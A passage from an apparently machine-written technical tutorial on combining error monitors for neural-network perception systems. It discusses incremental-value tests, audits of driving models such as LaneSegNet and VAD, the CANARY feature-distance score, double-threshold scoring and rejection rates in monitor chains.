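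| Feature distance, low confidence | 64 of 160 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Feature distance, high confidence | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| Glare, all signs | 23 of 120 (19%) | 97 of 880 (11%) |
| Glare, low confidence | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Glare, high confidence | 15 of 100 (15%) | 25 of 700 (4%) |

Used alone, the feature distance predicts errors better than the glare check. But among signs with the same softmax confidence, the error rate doesn't vary with feature distance, so measuring the distance as well adds nothing. Adding the glare check helps, because the network's confident answers are about four times as likely to be wrong in glare.

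In general, a signal B adds nothing to a signal A if P(error | A, B) = P(error | A). Real scores take many values, so engineers can't usually check this with a small table. They can run an incremental-value test instead:

1. Build the strongest monitor they can from the signals they already have.
2. Train a second version on the same data with the same procedure, adding only the new signal.
3. Score both versions on the same test inputs and subtract one AUROC from the other.
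4. Put a 95% bootstrap interval on the difference, resampling whole drives.

If the interval lies entirely above zero, the new signal helps on this kind of data. If the interval includes zero, its upper end shows how large a benefit the test could have missed.

### An audit of two driving models

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test on two driving models. The first, LaneSegNet, uses seven cameras to draw a map of the lanes around the car. Advani and colleagues matched its lanes with the true ones in each frame and counted a failure if they were more than 0.5 metres apart on average. They then trained small networks to predict these failures from different information:

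| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden features | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and hidden features | 0.811 |

The monitor in the middle row received 167 numbers that describe the predicted map, such as the confidence, length and curvature of the lanes and the distance between near-duplicates. These numbers probably work well because a bad map often looks wrong on its own, for example when two lanes lie on top of each other.

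Adding the hidden features changed the AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. When Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starting points, the average change was +0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273). Training the two monitors separately and combining their scores changed it by +0.0069 (−0.0021 to 0.0151). A small benefit is still possible, but it would hardly matter in use. With 20% of frames rejected, combining the scores lowered the failure rate among accepted frames from 32.86% to 32.78%.

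The second model, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Advani and colleagues tested it on recorded drives and compared its path with the human driver's. Their main definition of failure was an average distance of more than 2 metres between the two paths, but they tested several others. In this table of AUROC values, the middle column uses the car's own state (such as its motion), the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path:

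| Failure | Hidden features | State, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

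None of the combined monitors was significantly better than the one without hidden features.

A weaker baseline would have reversed the conclusion. Advani and colleagues also tested a definition of failure that included collisions. Under that definition, hidden features scored 0.844, higher than baselines using the car's state and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815). The baseline that used state, planned path and command together scored 0.900, higher than the hidden features.

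### Hidden features and the network's own answers

The audit weakens the claim that a monitor needs access to a network's hidden layers, but it isn't evidence for external monitors. Predicted lanes and planned paths are outputs of the monitored network, so a monitor that uses them is still internal. Adding the planned path to the car's state and command, which don't depend on the network, raised the AUROC for predicting whether the network was wrong from 0.753 to 0.900.

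Anyone who buys a closed network may be able to monitor it well enough from its outputs. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for this situation, SPROUT, in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. It computes up to nine uncertainty measures from the input and the classifier's output probabilities, and a second classifier uses them to accept or reject the answer. The measures include softmax confidence, entropy, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and agreement with other classifiers trained on the same task. Several of them probably overlap, as confidence and entropy do, so testing what each adds to the others could show which ones are worth computing.

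In principle, hidden features contain at least as much information as the outputs, because the network calculates its outputs from them. The result is about what a small monitor can learn from a limited number of labelled failures. For VAD, adding the hidden features increased the monitor's inputs from 24 numbers to 536, which gives it many more chances to learn patterns that don't hold on new drives.

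A more serious objection is that the planning test is partly circular. The label depends on the distance between the planned path and the human one, and the monitor already receives the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two failures in the table, whose labels depend on the positions of other road users and on a road map. The baseline monitor receives neither. The hidden features still gave no clear benefit.

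Those two tests reduce the circularity but don't remove it, because both labels still depend on where the planned path goes. For distance to other road users, there is also no score for the combined monitor. The two monitors scored almost the same separately, but they could have been catching different failures, which an incremental-value test is meant to detect.

A monitor can also score highly by recognising the type of manoeuvre. The driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor with an AUROC above 0.9 on the pooled data might do little more than detect turns.

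Advani and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They studied two models with deliberately simple monitors, and a more elaborate way of combining the signals might find additional information. The lane test excludes missing and invented lanes. The planning test used recordings, so VAD's mistakes never affected where the car went. They also call for tests under distribution shift, where hidden features might matter more because the network's outputs can look normal on unfamiliar inputs.

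### A study that found gains from hidden features

*SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with three driving models, including VAD. The models drove simulated routes themselves, and the monitors had to predict, up to two seconds ahead, collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route.

The SRP monitor reads the hidden features that represent other road users, the car itself and the road. It learns separate weights for each group and gives every element, such as one nearby vehicle, a risk score. It then combines the scores with a formula that lies between their average and their maximum, so that many harmless vehicles don't hide one dangerous one. The monitor adds 0.2% to 2.7% to the driving model's running time.

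The best of the simpler monitors measured how much the car's plans and controls changed from moment to moment. It originally used a fixed formula, but Liang and colleagues also trained a version on labelled failures. In each cell, the first number is the AUROC and the second is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision:

| Driving model | Plan changes, fixed formula | Plan changes, trained | SRP |
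|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715, 0.127 | 0.791, 0.231 | 0.833, 0.261 |
| UniAD | 0.751, 0.167 | 0.749, 0.218 | 0.868, 0.339 |
| VAD | 0.810, 0.131 | 0.790, 0.257 | 0.853, 0.320 |

SRP scored highest throughout, but part of its advantage over the fixed formula came from training on failures. On the precision–recall measure, training the simpler monitor closed more than three quarters of the gap to SRP for DriveTransformer, two thirds for VAD and under a third for UniAD. SRP also learned from labels for the type of failure, and without them its precision–recall score for DriveTransformer fell to 0.224, slightly below that of the trained simpler monitor.

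The choice of threshold also mattered. With thresholds set on separate validation routes, the fixed formula warned of 60% of DriveTransformer's failures and SRP warned of 44%, at similar false alarm rates. SRP warned of more failures than the fixed formula on the other two models.

Liang and colleagues say that their results don't separate the effect of the information in the hidden features from the effects of training labels and monitor design. They also didn't add the hidden features to a strong output-based monitor, so their study doesn't contradict the audit. The UniAD result is the best reason to think that hidden features might sometimes help. A direct test would train one monitor on the car's state and planned path, add SRP's features to it, and measure the change on the same simulated failures.

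### The part of the features that softmax misses

Shin and Kim investigated which feature distances give information beyond softmax confidence in image classifiers. Anthony and Kamnitsas advise using both kinds of score on medical images, but a badly chosen distance would mostly duplicate the confidence score.

Suppose the sign network's last layer has two features. The first is about 4 for "stop" signs and −4 for "give way" signs, and the second stays near 0 for both. The network computes its class scores from the first feature alone, because the second doesn't separate the classes. An image with features (0.5, 0) lies between the two classes. It has low softmax confidence and is far from both class means, so the distance flags an image that the confidence already flags. An image with features (4, 3) gets the same confidence as a typical stop sign, and only the second feature shows that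 it is unusual.

Real networks have hundreds of features, but training similarly concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the last layer uses. Shin and Kim found that a feature distance's AUROC rose by 5.6 points when they compared each image only with training images of its predicted class instead of with all training images. When they combined the distance with softmax confidence, this restriction raised AUROC by only about 0.2 points.

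Their monitor, CANARY, removes the directions that separate the classes and measures distance in what remains:

1. Take the last-layer features of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most and remove them. For a network with 768 features, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
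4. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a low percentile means an unusual distance or low confidence.
5. Combine the confidence percentile s_m and the distance percentile s_r into one score: S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

A higher S means a safer prediction. For each network, Shin and Kim tuned only the weight w, using ordinary images. With w = 0.9, an image at the 50th percentile on both measures scores −0.69. If more unusual features lower its distance to the 1st percentile, it scores −1.08, the same as an image at the 34th percentile on both.

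Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each under 77 shifts: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of naturally confusing photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. In 382 of these 385 combinations, its excess AURC was at least as good as that of softmax confidence. Its AUROC was at least as good in 379, and the largest shortfall was 0.0002.

The benefit is very consistent but usually small. In Shin and Kim's main table, the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the network with the strongest softmax baseline, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the one with the weakest. They found that weaker baselines gained more across all their networks, so engineers can estimate the benefit by checking how well softmax confidence predicts errors on ordinary images. The 385 results are less independent than they look, because 75 of each network's 77 shifts alter the same photographs.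 A weight between 0.70 and 0.95 also keeps the combined score close to softmax confidence, which limits how much worse than softmax confidence it could perform.

CANARY can't detect an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because neither the confidence nor the remaining features are unusual for such an image. Rare classes are also a problem, because a class with only ten training images has no 100th neighbour. Engineers would have to use a closer neighbour for that class and test the effect separately.

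### Two scores with two thresholds

CANARY merges two signals into one score, but a system can also keep them apart. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues use one score to decide whether an input is familiar and another to decide whether the answer is likely to be right. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores are above their thresholds:

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID.

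They propose two measures for such systems. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) tries every pair of thresholds and reports the best F1 score, calculated from

- precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified;
- recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

DS-AURC extends the area under the risk–coverage curve to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs can accept the same share of familiar inputs (the coverage), so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest error rate at each level of coverage and averages those error rates. Accepted OOD inputs count as errors.

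By these measures, the best pair of thresholds is always at least as good as the best single threshold, because setting τ_OOD low enough to accept everything leaves only the other score in effect. This guarantee holds only if the thresholds are chosen using the test labels rather than beforehand, so a better DS-F1 alone isn't evidence that a second score will help in use.

The size of the improvement is more informative. Li and colleagues combined softmax confidence with many other scores and tested them on two kinds of unseen classes: near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, such as textures or handwritten digits. The table gives DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better) for softmax alone and with the best second score:

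| Training data and test | Softmax alone | With best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |

The second score clearly helped with far classes but helped much less with near ones. DS-F1 changed even less, rising by at most 0.3 points on near classes and about 2 on far ones. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of many second scores. The same score was best in both ImageNet rows, but a different one was best in each CIFAR-100 row. None of the tests included familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as road signs in snow.

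Li and colleagues ran one test with thresholds chosen in advance. They set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested the system on handwritten digits. The F1 score was 24.4 with softmax alone, 24.9 with the second score alone and 26.0 with both. Choosing the thresholds on the digits themselves would have raised F1 by more than adding a second score did, to 30.3 with the second score alone and 31.9 with both.

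### Three monitors in a chain

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how false alarms change when several monitors can each reject an input. A monitor for operating conditions comes before the image-property and last-layer monitors in the chain. It checks the aircraft's distance from the runway, its approach angles and its roll, pitch and yaw. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway, marks something else, or draws a box that overlaps too little with the true one.

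These are the results on ordinary test images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the error rate among the images that the monitors accept:

| Monitors | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
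| Last-layer values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and last-layer values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image properties and last-layer values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

A useful monitor has to reject images that the network is more likely to get wrong than the rest. Catching errors that other monitors miss is not enough, because rejecting images at random would do that too. Dario and colleagues show that each of the monitors catches errors the others miss, and conclude from this that the monitors complement each other.

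The image-property monitor fails this test when added to the other two. It rejects another 13.1% of all images, and about 18% of those are errors, no higher than the error rate among the images the other two had accepted. The last-layer monitor does much better when added third. About 39% of the additional images it rejects are errors, twice the rate among the images the other two had accepted.

The image-property monitor might still be useful for rejecting foggy or noisy images, which it was built to detect, but it doesn't detect every kind of corruption. With medium "frosted blur", 38.6% of images caused errors. The image-property and last-layer monitors together rejected about a third of the images, and the error rate among the rest was 40.8%, slightly higher than before any were rejected.

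Engineers may consider many of the false alarms from the operating-conditions monitor correct, because those images come from outside the system's intended limits.

### The combined rejection rate

If either of two monitors can reject an input, the combined rejection rate is

r = r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the separate rates and r₁₂ is the share of inputs that both reject. Suppose each monitor rejects 5% of ordinary inputs. If they reject the same inputs, the combined rate is 5%. If they never reject the same input, it is 10%. If their rejections are independent, both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, so the combined rate is 9.75%.

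A second monitor that flags exactly the same inputs as the first causes no extra rejections but adds no protection. Monitors that complement each other usually have a combined false-alarm rate close to the sum of their individual rates. In the runway experiment, the first two monitors together raised false alarms on 27.5% of all images, compared with about 27.9% expected if their false alarms were independent.

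Three independent monitors that each reject 5% of ordinary inputs will together reject 14.3%. To keep the combined rate for two monitors within 5%, engineers can set each to reject 2.5%, regardless of how often both reject the same inputs. If their rejections overlap, each monitor can reject slightly more than 2.5%, and engineers can measure how much more using only a recording of ordinary driving.

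The pair of monitors should therefore be compared with the first monitor alone, using a threshold loose enough that it rejects as many ordinary inputs as the pair does. Suppose the first monitor catches 60 of 100 errors while rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs, and the pair catches 68 while rejecting 9.75%. If the first monitor alone would catch 70 at 9.75%, adding the second monitor is worse than loosening the first one's threshold.

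### Choosing one monitor or several

The choice depends on which failures engineers expect, what they can access, how much time they have per input and how many rejections they can tolerate. Here is one way to make it.

The first step is to list the expected failures, estimate how often each will happen, and decide what the system should do when it does. Softmax confidence or entropy is a good first candidate for detecting ambiguous images. For images of the wrong type, a good first candidate is a feature distance or an external monitor. Conditions that sensors can measure directly, such as speed or position, need a simple rule instead of an uncertainty score. Rare classes and groups need their own test sets.

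**2. Rule out what isn't accessible.** The candidates depend on how much of the network the engineers can use:

| Access | Candidates | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Autoencoder, pretrained encoder with a density model | One run of a separate model |
| Outputs as well | Softmax confidence, a small monitor trained on outputs | Very little |
| Hidden features as well | Feature distance, CANARY | A distance calculation or search |
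| Permission to retrain | Dropout, deep ensemble | Several runs of the network |

An engineer with labelled failures should include a monitor trained on the outputs, since it was the strongest candidate in the audit. A steering network that outputs only an angle has no softmax confidence, so an ensemble may be the natural baseline for it.

**3. A monitor that is too slow can be ruled out.** A camera that takes ten images per second leaves 100 milliseconds per image for the network and all its monitors. Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an autoencoder can run at the same time as the network or before it, so it may add no delay.

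They also use monitors to save time. A small network on the device answers first, and a monitor sends only the uncertain inputs to a large network on a remote server. A second monitor then checks the large network's answers. Across four tasks, this design halved remote requests with almost no loss of accuracy, and on two of them it was more accurate than the large network alone. It might suit a program that sorts medical scans, but not urgent decisions in a car, which can't rely on a remote server.

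**4. Set the total rejection rate.** This is the share of ordinary inputs that all the monitors together may reject. It depends on the fallback for rejected inputs. A doctor might be able to review one scan in ten, but a car that slows down for one frame in ten would be unusable.

**5. The next step is to find the best single monitor** by comparing the remaining candidates at that rejection rate, separately for each kind of failure. If the best one catches enough of each kind, the search can stop there.

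A second monitor should catch failures that the first one misses, so evaluators should run the incremental-value test on that kind of failure. They should then compare the pair with the first monitor alone at the same total rejection rate. Before looking at the results, they should decide how large an improvement would justify the extra resources, and they should keep the second monitor only if the interval supports an improvement of that size.

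**7. Merging the scores.** If both monitors lead to the same fallback, a combined score is simpler because it needs only one threshold. Separate thresholds make sense if the responses differ, for example if the system should refer an ambiguous scan to a doctor but reject an image that isn't a scan.

**8. Engineers should test the final system on a condition that played no part in the earlier steps,** such as snow for the car. Suppose softmax confidence caught most errors in rain but missed many in fog, so the engineers added an external monitor and set each method to reject 2.5% of ordinary frames. If the external monitor rejects nearly every snowy frame, they should check how many of the signs in those frames the network read correctly. If the network read most of them correctly, the engineers could replace the external monitor or raise its threshold, and they would need new footage for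 the next final test.
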